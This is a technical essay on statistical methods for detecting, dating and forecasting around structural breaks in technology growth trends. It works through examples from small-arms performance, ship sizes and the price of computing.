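Bai and Perron's algorithm fits each stretch separately, so it cannot handle kinks, where each line has to start where the last one ended. Doornik shows that the usual adaptation for kinks fits the wrong model, and he proposes another algorithm that moves one break at a time until no move improves the fit. He also tested series of 60 observations that contained two real kinks. With independent residuals, the test for a second kink detected it in 98 per cent of the series. When half of each residual carried over to the next, the rate fell to 39 per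 cent. Many technologies have fewer than 60 yearly observations, so an analyst who finds only one break should not assume that there was only one.

### The price of a year in BIC

BIC adds a penalty of ln n for each parameter, which is too small for a breakpoint year found by searching. Hall, Osborn and Sakkas (2017), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of the Residual Sum of Squares*, show why a year found this way should count as three parameters.

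Estimating an ordinary coefficient lowers the expected sum of squared residuals by one unit, where a unit is the variance of the random scatter, because the fitted line partly follows the noise. Searching for the break year lowers it by more. Suppose there is a real break and the analyst starts from its true date. Moving the date earlier or later usually worsens the fit, but sometimes a few stray observations make a different date fit better. The best gain from moving in one direction averages two units. Because the analyst can search in both directions and keep the larger gain, the average rises to three units.

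Yoshiyuki Ninomiya had found the same factor of three in 2005 for a series whose average shifts. In the simulations in Hall, Osborn and Sakkas's *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, a BIC with the heavier penalty was among the methods that performed well overall.

In the example with 40 observations, fitting two lines instead of one lowers the first term of BIC by 40 · ln(10/8), or 8.9. Each extra parameter adds ln 40, or 3.7, so the two extra coefficients add 7.4. The model with a break therefore has a BIC 1.5 lower than the single line's if the breakpoint year isn't counted as a parameter. Its BIC is 2.1 higher if the year counts as one parameter and 9.5 higher if it counts as three. This agrees with the F tests, in which the same break is significant if the year was fixed in advance but not if it was found by searching.

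For the small-arms models, ln 120 is 4.8, so a weight of three adds 14.4 points. Model E's score rises from −334 to about −320, 6 points behind model B at −326. Model E loses its lead at any weight above 1.7. With a weight of three, it would still be about 17 points ahead of the single exponential at −303, although these scores are not strictly comparable.

A weight of three for 1832 is debatable, because Kott and colleagues borrowed the year instead of searching for it. If the history of firearms had no influence on the choice, the right weight would be zero and model E would keep its lead of 8. It probably had some influence, so the weight should be above zero, but no formula gives the value. A weight of three is also only approximate for growth curves, because Hall and colleagues' argument excludes explanatory variables with a trend. It is probably too high for kinks, because moving a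 kink by a year changes the fit very little.

### How much data a test needs

A test may fail to find a break because there was none or because the record is too short. Its power is the probability that it detects a break of a given size. For a kink in the middle of an evenly spaced record, with n observations on each side and independent residuals, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is approximately

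σ · √(24 / n³)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. The cube makes long records very valuable. Twice as many observations on each side reduce the standard error by a factor of 2.8.

For a test at the 5 per cent level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a break, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors if the analyst fixed the year, about 3.4 if the analyst searched for a kink, and about 4.3 if the search also allowed a jump. The table applies these figures to a technology with one new device a year, whose doubling time falls from 20 years to 10. This raises the slope by 0.015 a year in base-10 logarithms. The first column gives the factor by which a typical device lies above or below the trend.

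| Typical scatter | Observations needed on each side, kink at a fixed year | Kink at a searched year | Searched year, jump allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.26 (σ = 0.1) | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Factor of 1.6 (σ = 0.2) | 32 | 36 | 43 |
| Factor of 2.5 (σ = 0.4) | 51 | 58 | 68 |

Even a doubling of the growth rate can therefore take decades to confirm. Doornik simulated series of 100 observations, each with a kink at the midpoint that raised the trend by two standard deviations of the scatter by the end of the series. His test missed the kink in 30 per cent of them. If shocks linger, so that half of each residual carries over to the next, the numbers in the table rise by a factor of about 1.4.

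A long early record cannot make up for a short recent one. If there are n₁ observations before the kink and n₂ after it, the n in the formula becomes 2n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂). A record with 100 observations before the kink and 10 after it is equivalent to one with about 18 on each side. Extending the early record further can never raise n above 20, twice the number of observations on the shorter side.

The small-arms record looks just long enough by this standard. The eight weapons whose attributes Kott and colleagues print differ from model B's curve by about a factor of 2.5. If the 120 weapons were evenly spaced in time, about 93 would date from before 1832 and 27 from after it, which is as informative as having 42 on each side. Detecting a fall in the doubling time from 60 years to 30 would take about 40 on each side if the breakpoint year is chosen by searching and the trend is allowed to jump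 there. If half of each residual carried over to the next weapon, it would take more than 55 on each side, and the record would be too short.

For the same reason, a failed test does not prove that growth was constant. In a record with 20 yearly observations on each side of a fixed year, a scatter of 0.2 and an early doubling time of 20 years, the standard error of the change in slope is 0.011. Even if the two fitted lines have exactly the same slope, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the later growth rate runs from a slow decline to nearly two and a half times the earlier rate. An analyst who finds no break should report that interval, so that readers can see which changes the data rule out.

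## Telling a break from steady acceleration or random drift

Even without a break, a record can fail the test for a single straight line if growth speeds up gradually, shocks never fade, or there is a change in what the analyst measures.

### Two lines through a smooth curve

Model B, the smooth curve that Kott and colleagues preferred, shows how easily gradual acceleration can pass for a break:

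log FoR = 1 + 0.00000827 · (t − 1200)²

Suppose small arms had followed this curve exactly from 1200 to 2018, with no scatter and the same number of weapons in every decade. A single straight line fitted to them has an R-squared of 0.94. Two separate lines split at 1832 raise it to 0.98, with a doubling time of 58 years before 1832 and 25 years after. The curve's own doubling time is 29 years in 1832 and practically the same in 1831 and 1833, but an analyst who saw only the results of these fits would conclude that the pace of progress more than doubled in 1832.

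A line fitted to data spread evenly along a stretch of this curve has the same slope as the curve at the middle of that stretch. The middle years here are 1516 and 1925, so the two doubling times compare the sixteenth century with the twentieth and do not show whether the trend broke in 1832. The same problem arises wherever the analyst divides the record.

| Dividing year | Doubling time before (years) | Doubling time after (years) | Level at the start of the second line, relative to the end of the first | R-squared |
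|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 121 | 33 | 0.6 times | 0.993 |
| 1609 | 89 | 30 | the same | 0.996 |
| 1700 | 73 | 28 | 1.6 times | 0.994 |
| 1832 | 58 | 25 | 3.2 times | 0.983 |
| 1900 | 52 | 24 | 4.5 times | 0.971 |

With the division at 1832, the lines even suggest that weapons suddenly became three times better in that year.

The best-fitting year is 1609, the midpoint of the record. This date depends on the coverage of the data, not on the history of firearms. If the record began in 1500, the best year would be 1759, and if it began in 1646, it would be 1832. Even with the full record, the best year would move to about 1640 if half of the weapons dated from after 1800.

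Realistic scatter does not prevent the mistake. Suppose 120 evenly spaced weapons lie above or below the curve by a typical factor of 2.3, which would give model B its published R-squared of 0.955. A Chow test at 1832 would then produce an F of about 40. The threshold for significance is only 6.4, even when the break year is chosen by searching the middle 70 per cent of the record.

A better test is to check for acceleration within each part. If growth was constant until 1832, weapons from 1200 to 1516 should have improved as fast as weapons from 1516 to 1832. On model B's curve, the doubling times for those two periods are 115 and 38 years. With the same 120 weapons and independent scatter, that difference would be about six standard errors, so a data set of this size should be enough to distinguish a break from steady acceleration if the analyst fixes the index weights beforehand.

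Ship sizes show how much the choice of baseline matters. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But the size of navy ships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead, and all the jumps in the two navy series disappeared.

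However, the hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for another forty years. A smooth curve can therefore account for every past jump and still describe the process wrongly.

### Shocks that never fade

Random drift can bend a record even when the underlying growth rate is constant. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

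log y(t) = log y(t − 1) + μ + shock(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change. The shocks add up because they never fade. With shocks of 10 per cent a year, a series will typically be a factor of 2 above or below the path of steady growth after 50 years.

Lasting shocks are plausible in technology because engineers rarely lose a good design once they have it. Measurement errors and temporary price swings fade, so a real series probably contains both lasting and temporary shocks. Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies by forecasting later costs from each past date, using only the data available by then. Its forecasts were more accurate on average than those of a fixed trend line, especially over short horizons. They could not test directly whether shocks last, since many of their series have only 15 or 20 observations, but their forecast errors were consistent with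 lasting shocks.

A technology might improve by 4 per cent a year on average, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 50 shocks then has a standard deviation of 10/√50, or 1.4 points, and the difference between the averages for two halves of a century has a standard deviation of 2 points. Growth of 2 per cent a year in the first half and 6 per cent in the second would therefore be only a two-standard-deviation difference. The doubling time would appear to fall from 35 years to 12, even though the underlying process had not changed.

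A gap at least that wide, in either direction, occurs in about 5 per cent of such series. In about a third, the growth rates of the two halves differ by at least 2 percentage points, for example 3 and 5 per cent. These figures are not extreme for a real technology. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of primary magnesium fell by 4 per cent a year over 40 years, with shocks of 9 per cent.

The usual break test makes the problem much worse because it treats long drifts away from the line as independent errors. In the example above, a single line fitted to the whole century typically has an R-squared of about 0.95, so the series would look like an ordinary exponential. Fitting a separate line to each half of the century cuts the average squared residual in half. Putting those averages into the Chow formula gives an F of 48, which the analyst reports as overwhelming evidence of a break.

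*Spurious Break* (1995), by Luis Nunes, Chung-Ming Kuan and Paul Newbold, examines where false break dates tend to fall. When the effects of shocks fade, the least-squares estimate of a break date works well under very general conditions. When shocks accumulate and there is no break, the estimate can place a false break near the middle of the series. In *Spurious number of breaks* (1996), Nunes, Newbold and Kuan showed that BIC selects far too many breaks in such series. They regard BIC as a proxy for what a person would infer from the graph, so inspecting the plot carefully does not prevent this error.

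Steady acceleration and random drift both tend to produce a break near the middle of an evenly covered record, so a date there deserves extra suspicion. Kott and colleagues did not find the year 1832 by searching, so its position about three-quarters of the way from 1200 to 2018 doesn't count in its favour.

### Testing growth rates instead of levels

The remedy for accumulating shocks is to test the yearly changes. Subtracting each logarithm from the next turns a random walk with drift into independent shocks around a constant average, and a change of slope becomes a change in that average. The analyst then calculates

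z = (g₂ − g₁) / (K · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where g₁ and g₂ are the average growth rates before and after the candidate year, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of yearly changes and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. For a year fixed in advance, z has to exceed about 2. For a search of the middle 70 per cent, Andrews's threshold works out at about 2.9, so the two halves in the example would have to differ by almost 6 percentage points.

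This protection makes real breaks much harder to detect. Suppose growth rises from 4 to 8 per cent a year, with yearly noise of 10 per cent. If each year's noise disappears by the next, a test for a kink at a fixed year needs about 11 observations on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the shocks are permanent, a test of growth rates needs about 98 on each side. In that case, an analyst with 50 years of data would have little chance of showing that a technology's growth rate had doubled.

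If shocks fade, using growth rates instead of levels would waste most of the information in the record. Casini and Perron describe a 2009 method by David Harvey and two co-authors that avoids having to choose between the two. It calculates one statistic from levels and another from yearly changes, and weights them by how persistent the shocks appear to be.

Small arms don't form a yearly series, so an analyst cannot simply subtract one year from the next, and the difference between two successive weapons would mostly reflect the peculiarities of those two weapons. But the formula still gives a rough idea of how much random drift it would take to produce a similar break. The two lines fitted to model B's curve grow at 1.2 per cent a year before 1832 and 2.8 per cent a year after it. For that gap to be a two-standard-deviation result of drift alone, lasting shocks would have to be about 9 per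 cent a year.

That is probably too much for such a slow technology. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line implies shocks of about 3 per cent a year for a technology that improves as slowly as small arms. The gap would then be nearly six standard deviations, or about four if successive shocks were as strongly correlated as their model allows. This is only a guide, because their data are modern costs rather than the performance of weapons. But it suggests that steady acceleration is a more plausible alternative to the 1832 break than random drift is.

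### S-curves and changes in what is measured

A technology that advances in bursts can also produce a false break. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's blog post, describes computing much as Kott describes weapons, as a succession of S-curves along one long-run trend. Suppose each curve lasts 60 years, with a doubling time of 120 years for the first 40 and 12 years for the last 20. Performance then doubles twice per curve, so the long-run doubling time is 30 years. Data covering only one curve would show a perfect break, at which growth became ten times as fast, while data covering five would show fluctuations around a constant trend.

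Small arms may be a case of this kind. In a lasting break, the faster rate would continue after the next change of technology. For infantry weapons, the test is whether the pace set by the first modern rifles continued through magazine rifles and assault rifles.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of seeing an S-curve in noise. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that short segments of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves that do not hold up in the long term. Its example is an optical method of making computer chips, whose apparent levelling-off did not last. Analysts therefore need separate evidence for an S-curve, such as a physical limit on the old technology, before they use it to explain away a break.

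The bend may come from the choice of measure. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. Grace counts it as one of the great jumps in the speed of sending 140 characters across the ocean. But a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so 1858 would not appear in a record based on messages that long.

Thresholds have a similar effect. Aeroplanes kept getting faster from 1903, but this progress didn't count towards the transatlantic speed record until one could fly the whole distance. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the best liners. The record then passed from ships to aircraft, which were improving much faster. The record could therefore show both a jump and a kink even if each technology had a constant growth rate.

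Whether to call that a break depends on the question. The faster trend is real for a traveller or a forecaster of crossing times, but it comes from combining two series, so it is not evidence that engineers had begun to innovate faster.

However, by Grace's quick count, 15 of 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The group had selected trends because people suspected jumps in them, so sharp changes are probably less common in technology trends generally.

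### Two studies of computing

Computing has one of the best-documented candidates for a real break. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from hand calculation and mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. He estimated that the most likely breakpoint in the price of computing power was 1944, but he could not distinguish that year from neighbouring years with much confidence.

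Neither this result on its own nor the good fit of the 1832 model rules out smooth acceleration. The date of the break does not settle the question either. Only 32 of the technologies with performance data come from before 1940. If growth had accelerated along a curve like model B's, with about 13 per cent of the devices spread over 1850 to 1945 and the rest over the following decades, the best-fitting break would still have fallen in the mid-1930s.

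The growth rates for separate periods are much stronger evidence. Nordhaus fitted a line with possible kinks every ten years from 1945. The table compares his estimates with a double exponential, the same type of curve as model D. Its two free parameters are set to match the fall in price from hand calculation in 1850, which was roughly 18-fold by the typical device of the 1940s and 7-trillion-fold by 2006. All the rates are logarithmic, so 69 per cent a year means the price halves every year.

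| Period | Fall in price estimated by Nordhaus (per cent a year) | Double exponential (per cent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 14 |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 20 |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 29 |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 42 |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 62 |
| After 1995 | 61 | 92 |

The smooth curve accelerates far too little in the 1940s and far too much at the end. Nordhaus's rates of progress rise abruptly after 1945 and then fall for three decades, whereas under steady acceleration they would have kept rising. Even if progress before 1945 was nearer 3 per cent a year, as another of his calculations suggests, the rate still rose about fifteenfold.

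Random drift is an even poorer explanation. With growth of 0.6 per cent a year before 1945 and 45 per cent afterwards, the gap would be a two-standard-deviation accident only if lasting shocks multiplied or divided the price by almost 4 in a typical year. Shocks that large would probably have moved prices by a factor of many thousands between 1850 and 1945, but prices changed little. Farmer and Lafond estimate yearly shocks of 38 per cent for DRAM, a type of computer memory. With shocks of that size, the gap would be seven standard deviations.

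The most awkward objection is that the measure of performance changed in the same year as the estimated break. Nordhaus rated machines by how fast they could add until about 1944, and by broader measures of computing power after that. He checked the effect of this change in two ways. Addition time alone, which he could follow from 1900 to 1978, improved at almost the same rate as his index. He also had a modern personal computer carry out a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By that direct test it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion on the index. This 15 per cent difference is too small to account for the break.

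Errors in the early data can't account for it either. Estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his early technologies. But a threefold error, spread over 90 years, changes the annual growth rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

A single S-curve is also unlikely, because fast progress continued for six decades as computing moved from relays and vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. Mechanical calculators had improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of 10, and the arrival of electronic switching and stored programs within a few years of each other in the 1940s is a plausible mechanism for a break. *Transcending Moore's Law* denies that the world wars had any meaningful effect on the long-term trajectory of computing. If this means that the pace was the same before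 and after the 1940s, Nordhaus's data contradict it, but the break he found could be real even if the war didn't cause it.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, are more cautious. They studied six measures: how much information devices could store, transmit and process, and the cost of each. They kept only record-breaking devices and allowed neighbouring observations to share the same deviation from the trend. Then they fitted four growth laws to each series: a single exponential, a double exponential, a hyperbola, and two exponentials that meet at a year chosen by search.

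They could reject the single exponential for all six measures. When testing it against two exponentials, they counted the breakpoint year as one ordinary extra parameter. This ignores their search for the year, but it makes little difference for a kink, because the 5 per cent threshold is 6.0 for two ordinary parameters and about 6.4 when the year is chosen by search.

Among the remaining laws, two exponentials had a better BIC than the hyperbola for five of the six measures, but the differences were too small for a clear ranking. Nagy and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not reject either the break or the smooth hyperbola in favour of the other. They also declined to interpret their best-fitting breakpoints as technological revolutions, and asked how anyone who allows two trends can know that a third will not follow. They quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one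 can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Nagy and colleagues ask which simple formula describes a whole century, and their model can treat several years of unusually fast progress as a long deviation from a smooth trend. This guards against false breaks but makes a real one harder to detect. Nordhaus covers many more devices, and his separate rates show how abruptly the pace changed in the 1940s, but he did not fit a smooth accelerating curve to his data. The comparison will remain incomplete until someone fits both kinds of model to the same devices and allows for lasting shocks.

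The case for a large and rapid change around 1945 is strong. It is less clear that 1945 divides the history of computing into two eras, each with a single growth rate, because the kink at 1985 is almost as statistically significant and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between the two dates. It is also hard to tell whether the change around 1945 took two years or ten, because there are so few reliable machines from before then.

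The 1832 break in small arms has much weaker support. Its rival, model B, fits nearly as well, and nobody has published separate growth rates for the periods before and after 1832 on a fixed index. The table lists the explanations an analyst should rule out and the observation that would distinguish each from a break.

| Rival explanation | What it produces | Observation that separates it from a break |
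|---|---|---|
| Steady acceleration | Faster growth after any dividing year, with the best fit near the middle of an evenly covered record | Growth also speeds up within each part; after a true break, each part has a constant rate |
| Random drift | Long stretches of fast or slow growth | The difference disappears in a test of yearly growth rates; a true break remains, if the record is long enough |
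| Successive S-curves | A plateau followed by a steep climb | The fast rate ends when the new technology matures; after a true break, it continues into the next technology |
| A change of measure | A bend or jump in the year of the switch | A measure available for the whole period shows no bend; a true break appears in it too |
| A threshold in the measure | A sudden jump when a device first qualifies | The device's underlying attributes were already improving at the same pace before it qualified |
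| A faster technology taking over the record | A kink, often with a jump | Each technology, plotted separately, keeps its own constant rate |

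## How precisely a break can be dated, and what that does to a forecast

Even when a break is real, the best-fitting year is an estimate. If chance had produced different inventions under the same growth rates, the best-fitting year might have been decades earlier or later. A confidence interval for the year expresses this uncertainty.

### Intervals around the best-fitting year

The most common method comes from a 1997 article by Jushan Bai. For a change in average growth with independent yearly shocks, the formula in Hansen's lecture slides simplifies to

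best-fitting year ± 11 · (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks and δ is the change in the growth rate. For a 90 per cent interval, 7.7 replaces 11.

If growth rises from 4 to 8 per cent a year and the shocks are 10 percentage points, the interval around the estimated break year extends 69 years in each direction. If growth rises from 4 to 24 per cent with the same shocks, it extends less than 3 years. For Nordhaus's break in computing, where growth rose from 0.6 to 45 per cent a year, the interval would extend about 8 years in each direction if the shocks were as large as those for DRAM.

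The formula does not include the length of the record. Distant observations help to estimate the two growth rates, but only observations near the break help to date it. Casini and Perron explain that as a record grows, the estimate settles on the right fraction of the record but never on the exact date. Measuring more often doesn't help either. Eo and Morley (2015) point out in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks* that with monthly instead of quarterly data, the interval contains three times as many periods and so covers the same stretch of calendar time.

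A kink between two straight lines is different if deviations from the lines fade quickly. The lines move apart as they get further from the kink, so distant observations help to locate the point where they met. The standard error of the year is approximately

2 · (σ/θ) · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here σ is the scatter around the lines, θ is the change in slope, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations before and after the kink.

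Suppose small arms had a true kink in 1832, where the doubling time fell from 58 years to 25. With 120 evenly spaced weapons that typically scatter around the trend by a factor of 2.3, the standard error of the estimated break year is 23 years, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1787 to 1877. If half of each weapon's deviation carried over to the next, the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. A data set of this size could therefore show that growth had changed, but not whether it changed in 1832, in 1849, the year of the Minié ball, or in 1866, when Prussia defeated Austria with breech-loaders.

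### Three methods compared

Elliott and Müller (2007), in *Confidence sets for the date of a single break*, showed that Bai's interval is often too narrow when breaks are of moderate size, so it contains the true date far less often than it should. In their alternative, the analyst assumes a break in each candidate year in turn and tests the data for a second one. If the candidate year is wrong, the true break lies elsewhere in the record and the test should detect it. The confidence set consists of every year for which the test finds no further break, and these years need not be consecutive.

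Eo and Morley keep every year that fits nearly as well as the best one. For a model whose errors have the same variance throughout, a year belongs to their 95 per cent set if

n · ln(SSR at that year / smallest SSR) ≤ 7.35

With 40 observations, the set includes every year whose sum of squared residuals (SSR) is within 20 per cent of the smallest. With 120 observations, the margin is about 6 per cent.

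They compared the methods on simulated series of 100 observations whose average shifts halfway through. In the table, the large shift is one standard deviation of the noise and the small shift is 0.4 standard deviations. All the sets are meant to contain the true date 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | Large shift: true date included | Large shift: average length | Small shift: true date included | Small shift: average length |
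|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | 90% | 23 | 87% | 94 |
| Elliott and Müller | 94% | 30 | 95% | 77 |
| Likelihood ratio | 96% | 18 | 96% | 58 |

The likelihood-ratio sets look best, although Eo and Morley gave them an advantage in length by allowing them to include only the middle 70 dates. With the small shift, most of those dates remain in the set. Eo and Morley also tested the methods on series with no break, where the set should include every date. The likelihood-ratio set covered the whole permitted range in 92 per cent of these series. The other two methods did so in only about 60 per cent, so they often appeared to narrow down the date of a break that had never happened.

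Other comparisons are less favourable to the likelihood-ratio method. Casini and Perron report that its sets often include the true date more than 95 per cent of the time and are longer on average than Bai's. Chang and Perron (2015), in *A comparison of alternative methods to construct confidence intervals*, found that Elliott and Müller's method was by far the best at including the true date as often as intended. But when shocks linger, Elliott and Müller's sets can grow towards the whole record as the break gets larger, when an analyst would want them to shrink.

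Growth curves cause problems for two of these methods. Eo and Morley's theory excludes explanatory variables with a trend, such as the calendar year, and Casini and Perron warn that the approximation behind Bai's formula works poorly for a change in the slope of a trend. Analysts can avoid both problems by working with yearly growth rates, but this loses power, as described earlier. For the date of a break in level or trend, Harvey and Leybourne (2014) built one kind of confidence set for shocks that fade and another for shocks that last, with a preliminary test to choose between them.

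The choice of method can greatly change how precisely a break appears to be dated. Hansen's model of US GDP fits best with a break in the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90 per cent interval for the date runs from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. Elliott and Müller's set runs from the second quarter of 1981 to the second quarter of 2011, almost the end of the data, and excludes the best-fitting date. Since Hansen thought there might be no break, the three-year interval is misleadingly precise. He recommends calculating both the interval and the set.

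A second series can help date a break more precisely if it changed at the same time. Eo and Morley dated the fall in the volatility of US output growth in the 1980s to within 18 quarters using output alone, and to within 8 quarters after adding consumption. Assuming a shared date for changes in the effective range and rate of fire of small arms could produce a precise but wrong answer, because the largest gains in range for ordinary infantry came in the 1850s and many of the gains in rate of fire came later.

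*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) applied break tests and dating methods to monthly growth in labour productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing from March 1947 to April 2001 (data described in *US Labor Productivity*). Later economists cited the article in support of a return to faster growth around the mid-1990s. The 650 monthly figures date a change in average growth hardly more precisely than 54 yearly figures would. The mid-1990s are also close to the end of the data. A search that leaves out the usual 15 per cent at each end cannot select a date after early 1993, so finding a break in 1995 requires searching closer to the end, where only a few years of data determine the new growth rate.

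### A known episode as an explicit prior

Bayesian statistics gives every candidate year a probability instead of sorting years into those inside and outside a set. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability of each year before looking at the performance data, and updates it according to how well each year fits. For the two-line model, a year's updated weight is approximately

prior probability · SSR^(−(n − k)/2)

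where k is the number of coefficients, four if the lines need not meet. This leaves out a factor that changes little between neighbouring years. Dividing each weight by the total gives the posterior, the probability of each year after seeing the data.

Suppose a record of 40 weapons has a sum of squared residuals of 8.0 for a break in 1850 and 8.8 for a break in 1832. With equal prior probabilities, 1850 is (8.8/8.0)^18, or about 5.6 times, as probable as 1832. If an analyst's prior, based on the percussion cap, makes 1832 ten times as likely as 1850, then 1832 ends up about 1.8 times as probable as 1850. This prior reverses the ranking, but readers can see that it contributed a factor of ten and can substitute their own.

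This reflects uncertainty about the date better than fixing the year at 1832, which gives every other year a prior probability of zero. But the prior must not come from the data under test. A prior that favours 1974 because growth slowed after the oil shock counts the slowdown twice. Analysts can guard against this by also reporting the posterior with equal prior probabilities for all candidate years. Eo and Morley found that sets built with equal priors behave very much like their likelihood-ratio sets.

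A posterior over years also assumes that a break occurred. Its probabilities add up to 100 per cent even for a series that grew at a constant rate, so the analyst has to either give "no break" a prior probability or test for a break separately.

### A gap of 148 years

No method can date a break precisely if it falls in a long gap in the data. For example, the eight weapons that Kott and colleagues list in their preprint include none between the Brown Bess musket of 1722 and the Berdan rifle of 1870. This example doesn't describe their actual small-arms model, because the full data set of more than 120 weapons is denser.

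With model B's weights, the line through the six weapons up to 1722 has a doubling time of 79 years. The second line has only two points, the Berdan and the M27 rifle of 2008, so it fits them exactly, with a doubling time of 24 years. Moving the break from 1722 to any year before 1870 leaves the same weapons on each side, so all these years fit equally well, with a sum of squared residuals of 1.20.

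The choice of break year still changes the history the model implies. With a break in 1723, the index drops at once to about a third of its previous level and then grows quickly. With a break in 1832, it jumps to about three times its previous level, and with one in 1869, to about six times. We can't tell from the data which history is right, because there are no observations of weapons in the gap.

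If the two lines have to meet, the best-fitting break year is 1778, where they cross. That date comes entirely from the assumption that there was no jump. Even with that assumption, moving the kink to 1832 raises the sum of squared residuals by only 7 per cent, which is far too little to rule 1832 out.

The data on these eight weapons also do not establish that there was a break. A single line leaves a sum of squared residuals of 2.64, which gives a Chow statistic of 2.4 for two separate lines. This is below the 5 per cent threshold, which is as high as 6.9 because fitting four coefficients to eight observations leaves only four degrees of freedom.

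### How much of the past to use

The uncertain date does not affect a forecast based on the eight weapons, because every break year in the gap gives the same second line. A forecaster needs the current growth rate, and the break year matters only for choosing which data to use to estimate it.

Data from before the break bias the estimate towards the old growth rate. Leaving them out removes the bias, but an estimate from a short recent period is noisy. In a 2007 study of this trade-off, summarised in Hansen's slides, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that after a single break, the best estimation period includes all the data since the break and some from before it.

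A simple case shows why. Suppose growth rose from 4 to 8 per cent a year, yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the forecaster knows when the break happened. If the estimate averages m years from before the break and n years from after it, its mean squared error is

(4m / (m + n))² + 100 / (m + n)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise. The table gives the square root of their sum, in percentage points of annual growth, when 50 earlier years are available.

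| Years since the break | Only data since the break | Best mixture | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.0 (all 50 earlier years) | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 (5 earlier years) | 3.6 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 1.8 (3 or 4 earlier years) | 2.7 |

Three years after a real doubling of the growth rate, a forecaster does better by averaging the whole record than by averaging only the data since the break. After 30 years, using the whole record is clearly worse. The best mixture of the two methods is only slightly more accurate than the better one alone, and in practice the forecaster would have to estimate the size and date of the break to find that mixture.

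Hansen draws a similar lesson from Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, where complicated procedures gained little. He says there is no good theory of forecasting after breaks and that recommendations conflict. He advises testing for a break, estimating its date, using only the data after it, and adding economic judgement. The table suggests an exception for very recent breaks, where even a correct date can lead to a worse forecast.

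### Averaging over years and allowing for new breaks

A forecaster can make a forecast for each candidate break year and average them, weighted by each year's posterior probability, instead of choosing one year. The spread between the forecasts becomes part of the stated uncertainty. The average should also include the forecast from the model without a break, weighted by that model's probability.

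For small arms, the forecast depends much more on whether growth became faster than on exactly when it did. Two lines fitted to model B's smooth curve, with the break at 1700, 1832 or 1900, imply improvement from 2018 to 2050 by a factor of 2.2, 2.4 or 2.5 respectively. A single line through the whole period has a doubling time of about 45 years and implies a factor of only 1.6.

Another break could occur before 2050, and past data allow only a rough estimate of the risk. If small arms had exactly one break in 800 years, and breaks occur at random, the 95 per cent interval for the frequency of breaks runs from about one every 140 years to less than one every 30,000 years.

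At the highest rate in that interval, the chance of a new break within 32 years is about 20 per cent. A break halfway through that period that changed the slope as much as the supposed break of 1832 would raise or lower the index in 2050 by a factor of about 1.3. Over a century, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the factor to about 2.2. A forecaster can account for this risk by simulating many futures, some with new breaks. The central forecast may barely move if speed-ups and slowdowns are equally likely, but the range around it widens quickly at long horizons.

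### The small-arms forecast for 2050

Kott and colleagues used their preferred model, the smooth curve B, to forecast infantry weapons in 2050. The curve gives a log index of 6.97 for that year, compared with 6.18 for the best weapon in their data. They concluded that the log index was likely to grow by about 0.80, a roughly sixfold improvement.

Growth along the curve accounts for only part of this. The curve is at 6.53 in 2018 and rises by 0.44, a factor of 2.8, by 2050. The other 0.35 is the gap between the best existing weapon and the curve. To cover both, the best weapon's index would have to double about every 12 years, while the curve doubles every 22.

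If deviations from the trend fade, the gap should close, and 6.97 is a reasonable forecast. If they last, as in a random walk with drift, a forecaster should start from the best existing weapon and add only the trend growth. The table compares these approaches. Its two-line and single-line forecasts use lines fitted to model B's curve because model E's growth rates are unpublished.

| Forecasting method | Log index in 2050 | Relative to the best existing weapon |
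|---|---|---|
| Model B's curve | 6.97 | 6.2 times |
| Two lines with a break at 1832 | 6.87 | 4.9 times |
| Best existing weapon plus the curve's growth | 6.62 | 2.8 times |
| Best existing weapon plus the second line's growth | 6.56 | 2.4 times |
| Single line through the whole record | 5.83 | 0.4 times |

The single line's forecast for 2050 is well below a weapon that already exists, so some form of acceleration is needed to describe the recent level. But replacing the smooth curve with a break at 1832 shifts the forecast by only 0.10, while changing the starting point shifts it by 0.35. For this forecast, the dispute over the break matters less than why modern weapons are below the curve.

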